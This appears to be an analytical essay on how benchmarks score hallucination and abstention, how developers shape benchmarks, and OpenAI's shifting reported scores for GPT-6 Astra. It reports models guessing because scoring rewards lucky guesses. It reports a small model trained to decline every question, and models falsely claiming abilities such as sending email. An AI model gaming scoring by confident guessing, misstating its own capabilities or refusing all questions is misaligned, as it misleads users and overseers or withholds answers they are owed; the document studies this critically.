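The newer tests don't necessarily treat abstention better. Long projects in office work, coding and science make up 55% of version 5 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One of these tests, FrontierCode 2.0, grades a code change on whether the program's maintainers would accept it. A model that reports that it couldn't fix a bug presumably gets no more credit than one that submits a broken fix, although the report would save the maintainers time. The survey's list of benchmarks is out of date, but its main point probably still applies to many of their replacements.

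Harsher grading doesn't discourage guessing by itself. AA-Paperclip, a new test of reading documents such as invoices and research papers, counts a document as correct only if all 15 answers about it are right. If a model is sure of 14 answers and 30% sure of the last, it should guess, because a guess has a 30% chance of earning full credit and a blank earns none. Similarly, a rule that gave no credit to a report containing a serious hallucination would discourage guessing only if the model could leave out a doubtful point, or say it was unsure, and still get credit for the rest.

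### Can a separate hallucination test be enough?

A single test is enough to fix some faults. The preprint gives the example of a model that starts too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can measure this and train it away, because the opening word hardly affects any other score. A hallucination test alone is not enough to fix guessing, because a model that stops guessing does better on that test but worse on every test that gives credit for lucky guesses. The preprint also quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which says hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

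Since January 2026, however, a prominent general ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has included a hallucination benchmark. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate. The method of answering every question twice gives a rough idea of whether this weighting is enough to reward abstention. On SimpleQA, the method cut Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers from 71% to 61% and its wrong answers from 28% to 9%. The same changes on AA-Omniscience would lower the model's index score by 1 point for accuracy. But they would also add about 3.7 points, because the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, would fall from about 97% to 23%.

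The net gain would be about 2.7 points. If accuracy also fell by 10 points on the HLE questions, which make up another 10% of the index, the gain would still be 1.7. A developer would lose by adopting the method only if it lowered scores on the other 85% of the index by more than about 3 points on average. A separate test can therefore outweigh the others if it is part of the headline score. This weakens the claim that existing benchmarks must change, but it supports the broader point that abstention has to count in the rankings developers care about.

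A developer can respond to a separate test such as AA-Omniscience by training a model to abstain on short factual questions, where the test rewards abstaining, and leaving it to guess elsewhere. Changing the existing benchmarks would cover more kinds of work.

Another ranking, the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), contains the closest thing to the original proposal. The index tests models on choosing between options and extracting facts from documents. Version 2, released in November, added multiple-choice questions from HLE with an extra option to decline, worded in ten different ways, and version 2.1 kept this test. The index also has a new main score, from 0 to 100 per question. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, and the model's confidence determines how far above or below. This rewards calibration on an existing, well-known exam, but the test makes up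 only 15% of an index for a specialised group of models.

Other groups have made similar changes. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for the net score, so a competitor of OpenAI was already using a measure that penalises errors. The timing doesn't show that the proposal caused any of these changes, and the proposal itself builds on Chow's work from 1970.

### Is the architecture to blame?

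Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, reject the idea that scoring is the main cause of hallucination. Chatbots run on transformers, neural networks that compute a likely next word from the words before it. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that this process tracks which words go together and has no access to facts. When the training text hardly covers a topic, they say, the network has only a weak pattern to work from and fills the gap with something plausible. They conclude that rewarding the network for admitting ignorance can't work reliably, because it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing.

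Their evidence comes from testing a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's answer against a structured database and blocks anything the database doesn't support. In tests on facts about US rivers and about philosophers, every answer that passed the check was correct. Models that were prompted or trained further, without the check, still gave false answers.

The experiment shows that an external check can stop false answers where a reliable database exists. The design nearly guarantees this result, since the system passes only answers that match the database. The experiment doesn't rule out reducing hallucinations through better incentives, and Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that incentives may make guesses less frequent. Also, no complete database exists for most questions people ask a chatbot.

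Their claim that a model can't tell when to abstain is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results. The model correctly answered 43.5% of the questions it attempted, but only about 9% of those it had declined to answer until told to guess. It therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The ability is far from perfect, since more than half of the answers it gave without being told to guess were still wrong.

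Both sides expect a base model to make things up about facts it hasn't seen, and both accept that a system limited to a database can avoid this. The objection is a good reason to doubt that new scoring rules will eliminate hallucination in a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but a weak argument against using them to reduce hallucination.

### Who decides the penalty?

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, so the preprint proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question, even an arbitrary or random one. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains more often will score higher than others under some penalties and lower under others.

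Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescores eight older models on SimpleQA and shows that a hidden penalty can decide which model ranks first. When the penalty rose from 1 to 2, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which attempted only a quarter of the questions, rose from fourth to first. Ravikumar, who works at Amazon but wrote the paper independently, suggests publishing scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can use the one that reflects how much wrong answers matter to them. This seems the best answer for closed rubrics, although a leaderboard with one overall ranking would still need a single penalty or a way of averaging across them.

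Penalties also magnify the effect of faulty questions. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that answers every question correctly but is marked wrong on 6.5% of them because of errors in the answer key loses 6.5 points per 100 questions under accuracy scoring. If the benchmark deducts a further 3 points for each wrong answer, the model loses 26. Benchmark owners would have to correct their answer keys before adding large penalties.

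Models may also abstain more often for some groups of users than for others. A model might decline medical questions in Swahili more often than in English, and a good overall score would hide this. Ravikumar recommends reporting abstention rates for different groups alongside accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty. If a model abstains more in Swahili but would have been just as accurate as in English, Swahili speakers are missing out on answers it could give.

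The proposal is harder to extend to long tasks. A short question allows a clear choice between answering and abstaining, but a report or a programming project involves hundreds of smaller choices. Ravikumar leaves this problem open, so the proposal in its present form could cover only part of a modern index.

### Would new scores change how developers train models?

Developers see a benchmark score after training and don't have to act on it. They can also reduce hallucination without changing benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its earlier o4-mini had higher accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy on that test can't have decided the release. Ravikumar calls this the strongest objection to benchmark reform and accepts that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention through training.

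Ravikumar replies that such training helps when a model registers its own uncertainty but not when it is confidently wrong, and that only a change in scoring would push developers to fix the remaining errors. Ravikumar acknowledges that this is a conjecture, and it isn't obvious why a new score would succeed where training had failed. Ravikumar would consider the claim that reform is necessary refuted if a model had an error rate below 10% on a suitable set of unanswerable questions without any scoring reform.

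There is better evidence that models change their behavior when the training itself rewards abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, while the reward for "I don't know" varied between runs. The table shows some of the results.

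| Model | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite | Before training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite | 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen gave 17 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about 17 fewer correct ones, so its net score stayed at about 38. The model still learned roughly the behavior that the reward encourages. At 0.3, answering is worthwhile only above 65% confidence, and the answers Qwen gave up would have been right only about half the time.

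Granite's results show how sensitive a model can be to the reward for abstaining. A small negative reward changed almost nothing, while a reward of 0.3 taught the model to decline every question. Jha and colleagues tested on about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these shifts are far too large to be due to chance.

Rewarding abstention didn't work by itself on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, so it almost never earned the reward that would have taught it to abstain. After training, it abstained on none. Jha and colleagues then added an earlier step, in which they trained it on medical examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After the reward training that followed, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct ones from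 46% to 35%.

This and Mohamadi and colleagues' finding that a training penalty cut wrong answers on mathematics problems show that the reward matters in small models. They don't show that changing a public benchmark would lead a developer to change the reward. A benchmark affects training most directly when developers use its questions for training as well as testing. Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made models more likely to invoke tools they didn't have. That training gave no credit for declining. If developers trained with a benchmark's new scoring rule as well as its questions, the rule would affect the model directly.

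Results on AA-Omniscience have been mixed since it joined the Intelligence Index. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, and by December Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4%. Anthropic's rate barely changed, from 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, but accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. These comparisons are rough because the questions changed in between, but Google's models seem to have become far more likely to abstain when they can't answer correctly, while Anthropic's improved mainly in accuracy. Both developers faced the same index, so its scoring can't alone have determined how they trained their models.

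## How developers' interests enter the design of a benchmark

Developers can influence a benchmark before any model is tested on it. They may pay for it, own the questions, see them early, choose the topics and the scoring rule, or supply the grader. Any of these arrangements can favour the developer's models without anyone intending it, and some can work against them. The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, because its maker published the terms of its deal with OpenAI.

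### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. It doesn't test abstention, because wrong and missing answers both earn 0 points, and the model is told this in the prompt.

The research institute Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had scored just over 25%, while other models had scored less than 2%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until then.

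Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions for all but a held-out set of 50, for which it gets only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 launch.

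Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or write them up in online editors, to prevent leaks. In January 2025, in what Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal", critics complained that OpenAI had had most of the problems all along, and that some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known of its involvement.

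Epoch replied that high-quality problems are expensive, and that it had approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. It conceded that it should have been more open with contributors. The contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it hadn't done so systematically.

Epoch staff also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, and it doesn't prevent a developer from running many trial versions of a model on the problems and keeping the methods that score best. This raises the score even if no model trains on the problems. Rivals can't do the same, because they don't have the problems.

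If early access helped OpenAI, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it holds than on the 50 in the held-out set. That comparison wasn't available when OpenAI announced its score, because Epoch was still finalising the held-out set in January. The test is also rough, because for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap would have to exceed roughly 13 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also has the wording of the 50 problems, so its mathematicians could in principle solve them.

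Ownership also limits who can look for mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Google's researchers could correct OpenAI's SimpleQA because its questions were public, but they couldn't have done the same for FrontierMath. Keeping problems secret protects them from leaking into training data, so some loss of outside checking is probably unavoidable. But only one of the companies being tested on FrontierMath could check its problems.

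### What independent testing of o3 found

Epoch published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported. The model scored about 10%. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December figures had included a lower score that matched Epoch's, and the 25% score came from a version with more computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the launch that o3 reached 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings".

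The two tests differed in other ways too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used better supporting software and may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The model had also changed. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said publicly that the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. ARC Prize, which runs a separate reasoning test, likewise distinguishes the December model, o3-preview, from the one OpenAI released. On that test, o3-preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more.

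With so many differences, the drop from 25% to 10% can't show whether OpenAI benefited from seeing the problems. The lower score is evidence against memorisation, because OpenAI had most of the solutions well before it released o3, and a model that had memorised them would have scored far above 10%. The results don't rule out a subtler advantage from using the problems to choose training methods.

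*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch later tested a Google system on FrontierMath's hardest tier under stricter conditions. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. Epoch still had to enter secret problems into Google's software and trust Google not to look at them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind has since piloted cryptographically secure environments for such tests.

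### Who made the main abstention and factuality benchmarks

AI developers created, and apparently funded, several of the benchmarks that measure abstention or hallucination. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, doesn't build models.

| Benchmark | Maker and apparent funder | Who holds the questions | Grader | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (2024) | OpenAI | Public | A ChatGPT model | OpenAI's o1-preview |
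| FACTS Grounding (January 2025) | Google | Half public, half held by Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| AbstentionBench (2025) | Meta | Public | A Llama model | OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
| AA-Omniscience (November 2025) | Artificial Analysis | 10% public, the rest held by Artificial Analysis | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus |
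| FACTS suite (December 2025) | Google | About half public, half held by Google | Gemini models for at least two of its four tests | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |

Meta also made HalluLens, which generates new questions for each test, so there is no fixed set to leak.

The developer's own model came first on three of the four benchmarks made by developers. This is weak evidence of bias, because OpenAI and Google build some of the best models and would lead some fair tests. A better check is whether a model does as well on similar tests that its developer didn't design. Gemini 3 Pro passes this check for questions answered from memory. It led GPT-5 by about 21 percentage points in Google's FACTS suite, and by 22 when Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, ran both models on OpenAI's SimpleQA.

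### Topics and difficulty

A developer might choose topics that its models handle well, perhaps just because its staff know those topics best. Its models would then do better on its own benchmark than on others meant to measure the same thing. Google's FACTS suite takes its memory questions from subjects that many users ask about, and requires each answer to appear in Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search engine, proposed the answers and found the supporting pages. Three people then checked each question and answer. They could correct a wrong answer, but they never saw the questions for which Gemini had found no support. Excluding those questions might favour Google's models slightly if they and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar weaknesses.

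Screening questions with a developer's own models tends instead to put those models at a disadvantage, as with SimpleQA. Google screened questions this way for FACTS Search, the part of the suite in which models use a search engine. Every question had to be one that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer correctly without search, and some also had to be too hard for a Gemini model that could search the web. The results in *The FACTS Leaderboard* are consistent with such a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of 15 models on FACTS Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th, although Pro came second on the memory questions. But the 2.5 models may simply have been bad at searching. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro came first, so any disadvantage didn't extend to it.

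For the memory questions, Google avoided the problem by keeping only those that five models with public weights all got wrong. This treats the commercial models in the published ranking more evenly, but comparing them with the five on the same questions would be unfair.

Google also avoided an obvious advantage on FACTS Search by having every model use the same search engine, from Brave, a Google competitor.

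### Choosing the metric

A developer that has seen some results could pick a scoring rule that favors its models. Readers can check for this by rescoring the results under other rules, if the developer publishes the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

The FACTS suite ranks models by accuracy, which suits Gemini 3 Pro because it rarely abstains. It declined to answer only 1.4% of the memory questions, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5 and 31.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But it got so many more of these questions right that it would still have come first with a penalty of 10 points for each wrong answer.

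On FACTS Search, the metric matters more:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 72.0 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 64.5 | 24.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 63.3 | 33.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 61.8 | 37.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads at a penalty of 1, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet overtakes it at about 3.7. A summary table in the same paper gives Sonnet's accuracy as 74.5%, which would put it ahead at a lower penalty. The models were not told about these penalties before they answered.

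The choice matters even more for FACTS Multimodal, which asks about images. A reply counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, the reference facts or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9% on this measure, Gemini 3 Pro 46.1% and GPT-5 44.1%, too close to rank given the margins of error. Google's models were better at including the essential facts and OpenAI's at avoiding contradictions. A ranking based only on contradictions, which are closer to hallucinations, would have put three OpenAI models first with about 65% each, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 57.3%. Google's combined measure is defensible, since a reply can avoid all contradictions by saying very little, but someone who mainly wants a model that doesn't make things up would rank the two companies differently.

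OpenAI's choice of metric for SimpleQA also suited its models. Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score as a single-number measure, and on it GPT-4o narrowly beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.4 to 35.0. But GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and Claude 36.1%, so Claude would have scored higher with any penalty above about 0.4 points per wrong answer. Wei and colleagues explained in their paper that the F-score can reward guessing, and thanked Adam Kalai, later the Nature paper's lead author, for pointing this out. They also suggested penalties as an alternative and published the figures needed to compare the two, so it is hard to believe that they picked the F-score to hide a weakness.

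### Graders that favour their own maker's models

A developer that supplies the grading model may introduce an unintended bias. The grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and models from one company often write alike. With this bias, the developer's grader would score the developer's models higher than other graders would on the same replies.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favor their own replies. They had three models grade every reply, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three were also being tested. On average, a model rated its own replies 3.23% higher than those of other models. The table gives the scores of the five best models on the public half of the questions.

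| Model tested | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.4 | 77.4 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88.1 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.4 | 73.8 | 81.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 70.7 | 78.5 |

Claude ranked itself first, but GPT-4o ranked itself last of the five. On the private half of the questions, Claude's grader gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a lead of more than five points. Self-preference therefore seems real on average but small and uneven. It also doesn't explain why Google's models took the top three places overall. OpenAI's grader gave the best Gemini model a lead of 7.5 points over the best model from another company, while Google's grader gave it a lead of only 0.8.

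Google's grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also the most lenient. Jacovi and colleagues found that it accepted about 56% of the replies that people had marked as unsupported, compared with 45% for Claude and 32% for GPT-4o. A grader that misses so many errors raises every model's scores and may hide real differences between models.

Google later went back to a single grader for parts of the FACTS suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the memory questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the search questions. Google's researchers checked Gemini's grading of the memory questions against a panel that added OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and report that the rankings stayed the same. This is reassuring, though Gemini was also on the panel. A grader also has less room for favouritism when it only compares a short answer with a reference.

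### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark on which a rival's model came first. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, presented it as a test of reliability. It has 544 easy prompts in groups of four similar ones. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. To do well, a model must answer all four versions correctly on every attempt. Like FrontierMath, the exam provides little information about abstention.

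OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with consistently correct answers on 92.4% of the groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, stresses that no Google model topped the list.

This benchmark and FACTS measure different abilities and came out almost a year apart, so Google's models could deserve their results on both. Neither set of results proves that Google designs fair or unfair tests.

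The way Google chose the prompts may have favoured OpenAI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models made at least one mistake in four attempts. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. The exam therefore probably has more prompts that exposed weaknesses in Google's and Anthropic's models than in OpenAI's. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, OpenAI's would have a small advantage. The effect may be slight, because the five models were older than the top-scoring ones. With 136 groups, the top score also has a margin of error of four or five points.

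### Companies that sell training data and rank their customers

A company can have a stake in how models rank without building them. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to model developers and also publishes rankings called the SEAL leaderboards, which use secret questions. Secrecy helps keep the questions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

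*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes how rankings could be biased when the company that runs them also sells training data to model developers. The company has a financial reason to choose questions that favor its customers' models. Even if it chooses questions fairly, it may sell training tasks that resemble them. The people who write the training data may also judge the replies, and they may prefer models that have learned to write as they do.

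The paper simulates this last problem, using AI models in place of the staff of two data companies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model from the French developer Mistral on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' replies to 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time.

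The paper reports a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. But both numbers come from the same disagreement over 93 comparisons, divided by different totals, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement is due to each grader. GPT-4o's nearly even split might mean that it was fair and Claude was biased, or that the copy trained on Claude's answers was better and GPT-4o underrated it. A third grader with no connection to either copy would have helped separate these explanations.

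Even so, the disagreement is large enough to matter. When the results are converted into Elo ratings, a system from chess that some leaderboards use, the copies are 7 points apart with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points apart with Claude. People in the field publicly debate gaps of 5 to 20 points. The effect might be smaller with human judges, who vary more than copies of one model.

The authors found no sign of such a bias in the SEAL rankings at the time, so their argument concerns a risk rather than a known case. They want evaluators to disclose their financial ties to developers. One of the two, Pratyush Maini, was himself affiliated with DatologyAI, which helps developers select training data.

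### The case for involving developers

Some of these benchmarks probably wouldn't exist without developers. Three people had to check each of the 2,104 memory questions in the FACTS suite. FrontierMath needed dozens of research mathematicians, and Epoch had looked for other funders first. OpenAI also released SimpleQA for free, and Meta did the same with AbstentionBench, so anyone can run either test on a rival's model.

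Developers also know where their models fail, and they can test ideas on unreleased models. Epoch adds that working with industry sponsors makes a benchmark more influential. A company is more likely to act on the results of a test it helped to design, which matters if the aim is to change how developers build models.

The terms of a funding deal can matter more than the funding itself. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest tier and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. The OpenAI contract also left Epoch free to publish results, but it let OpenAI decide when the public would learn of its funding and gave OpenAI most of the benchmark's answers.

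## Checking the scores that developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, and some of these scores come from tests that outsiders can't run. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra included a hallucination rate from an internal benchmark. The published rate halved within hours and then went back up.

### How Astra's hallucination rate changed

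In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's post. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The archived copies up to 3:11 p.m. listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, but one from 5:20 p.m. listed 2%. By the following evening, the listed rate was 4.2% again. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell and then rose, as did some scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

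| Reported score | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

The last column comes from OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra* as it stood on 5 September. By 10 September the post had changed again, with the FrontierMath score of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, rising from 87.8% to 90.2%. All these FrontierMath scores fit a test of 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 points. If the test is that size, Fable 5.1's temporary fall of almost ten points came from four problems.

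Some revisions raised competitors' scores. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. Forlini notes that scores for rivals' models usually come from published leaderboards, but according to a footnote in the post, OpenAI tested the Claude models on this benchmark itself. The scores it raised were therefore its own measurements. Astra stayed ahead with 63.4%.

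An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The company said it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It said it couldn't disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. It had earlier blamed a software bug and then an internet outage.

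Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They said a company can rerun tests very quickly and that doing so helps its marketing.

The revisions fit either account. OpenAI restored the less flattering rate within about a day, which is evidence against a plan to mislead, though Fortune may already have been asking about it. The main problem is that OpenAI didn't explain what had changed, so readers can't tell whether the 2% came from a new run, another version of the model or a mistake in the table.

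OpenAI handled a later correction better. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, has a dated change log. In an entry for 22 September, OpenAI explains that it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly, though the log doesn't give the old scores. Chen would like such explanations to become an industry norm.

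### What the 4.2% measures

The launch post lists the 4.2% under "Internal hallucination benchmark" and doesn't define it. Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card gave barely any details of this test, not even the number of items.

The card's section on hallucinations supports their complaint. It describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. The section doesn't state the number of conversations or identify the grader. Elsewhere, the card does give test sizes, such as 1,810 attacks for a security test and 54,218 tasks for a simulation of coding work.

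The 4.2% may not come from this test. The launch post lists it among the alignment results, next to tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. The post also mentions a "capability-hallucination" evaluation, which counts a model's misleading claims about its own abilities, and says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. That is close to the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%, which is 2.9. The 4.2% therefore probably measures false claims such as a promise to send an email when the model can't send one. If so, it provides little information about how often Astra gets a date or a name wrong.

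Few readers of the coverage would have realised this. The Next Web (2026), for instance, reported simply that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%". The post gives no results on this test for Anthropic's or Google's models, so the figure can't show whether Astra hallucinates less than its competitors.

### Could the revision be due to chance?

If each model answered every question once, the test had at least 189 questions, the smallest number that could produce both published rates, 4.2% and 12.2%. With 189 questions, Astra would have made 8 errors and Sol 23. The test could be smaller if OpenAI averaged several runs.

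Suppose someone tests the same model twice, each time on n new questions, and its underlying error rate is p. The difference between the two results should exceed the following margin only about 5% of the time:

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For Astra, the midpoint between 2% and 4.2% is 3.1%. With 500 questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.031 × 0.969/500), or about 2.1 percentage points. The table gives the margins for four test sizes. The last column applies the same method to the gap between the two models.

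| Questions in the test | Astra (revised by 2.2 points) | Sol (revised by 2.8 points) | Astra against Sol (8 points apart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With 200 questions, chance could easily explain both revisions. With 500, Astra's revision is borderline, and with 1,000 or more, chance is unlikely to explain either. If OpenAI reran the same questions, chance would normally produce smaller differences, because the questions would be equally hard both times.

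Both rates later returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI restored the old results and didn't run the test a third time.

Astra's lead over Sol is larger than the margin at all four sizes, so it is probably real. The extent of the lead is less certain, because Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original post and 4.7 times in the revised one.

### Choices that move a reported rate

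**Model version.** One name can cover several models. In the launch post, "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version that OpenAI offers to programmers and in its work products, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different one. OpenAI had also released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August under the same name. The Astra system card warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at their launch.

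Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how long they work on an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how results change across several levels of effort. For the August release, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest. The Astra post instead reports the "maximum at any effort", which for hallucinations presumably means the lowest rate, so people who use a faster setting may see more errors. But the system card says that Astra's improvement over Sol on factual errors was especially large at very low effort, so this choice doesn't necessarily exaggerate Astra's lead.

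**Tools and limits.** ARC Prize found that Astra scored 63% on its ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with the standard software and 99.9% with a more powerful setup. Limits on task length also affect scores. OpenAI raised the score it reported for Sol on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then later changed it back. According to a footnote, the lower score results from a limit of 300 turns, which real customers wouldn't face. Astra scored 39% on this test, about seven times Sol's lower score and 3.4 times the higher one. For hallucination tests, the most important tool is usually web search, which halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard.

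A developer that runs a test several times can report the average or the best result. Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 4.2% and the developer tests it five times, each time on 500 new questions. The lowest of the five results will be about 3.2% on average. This bias is smaller if every run uses the same questions. Reporting the best result across several effort levels introduces some of the same bias.

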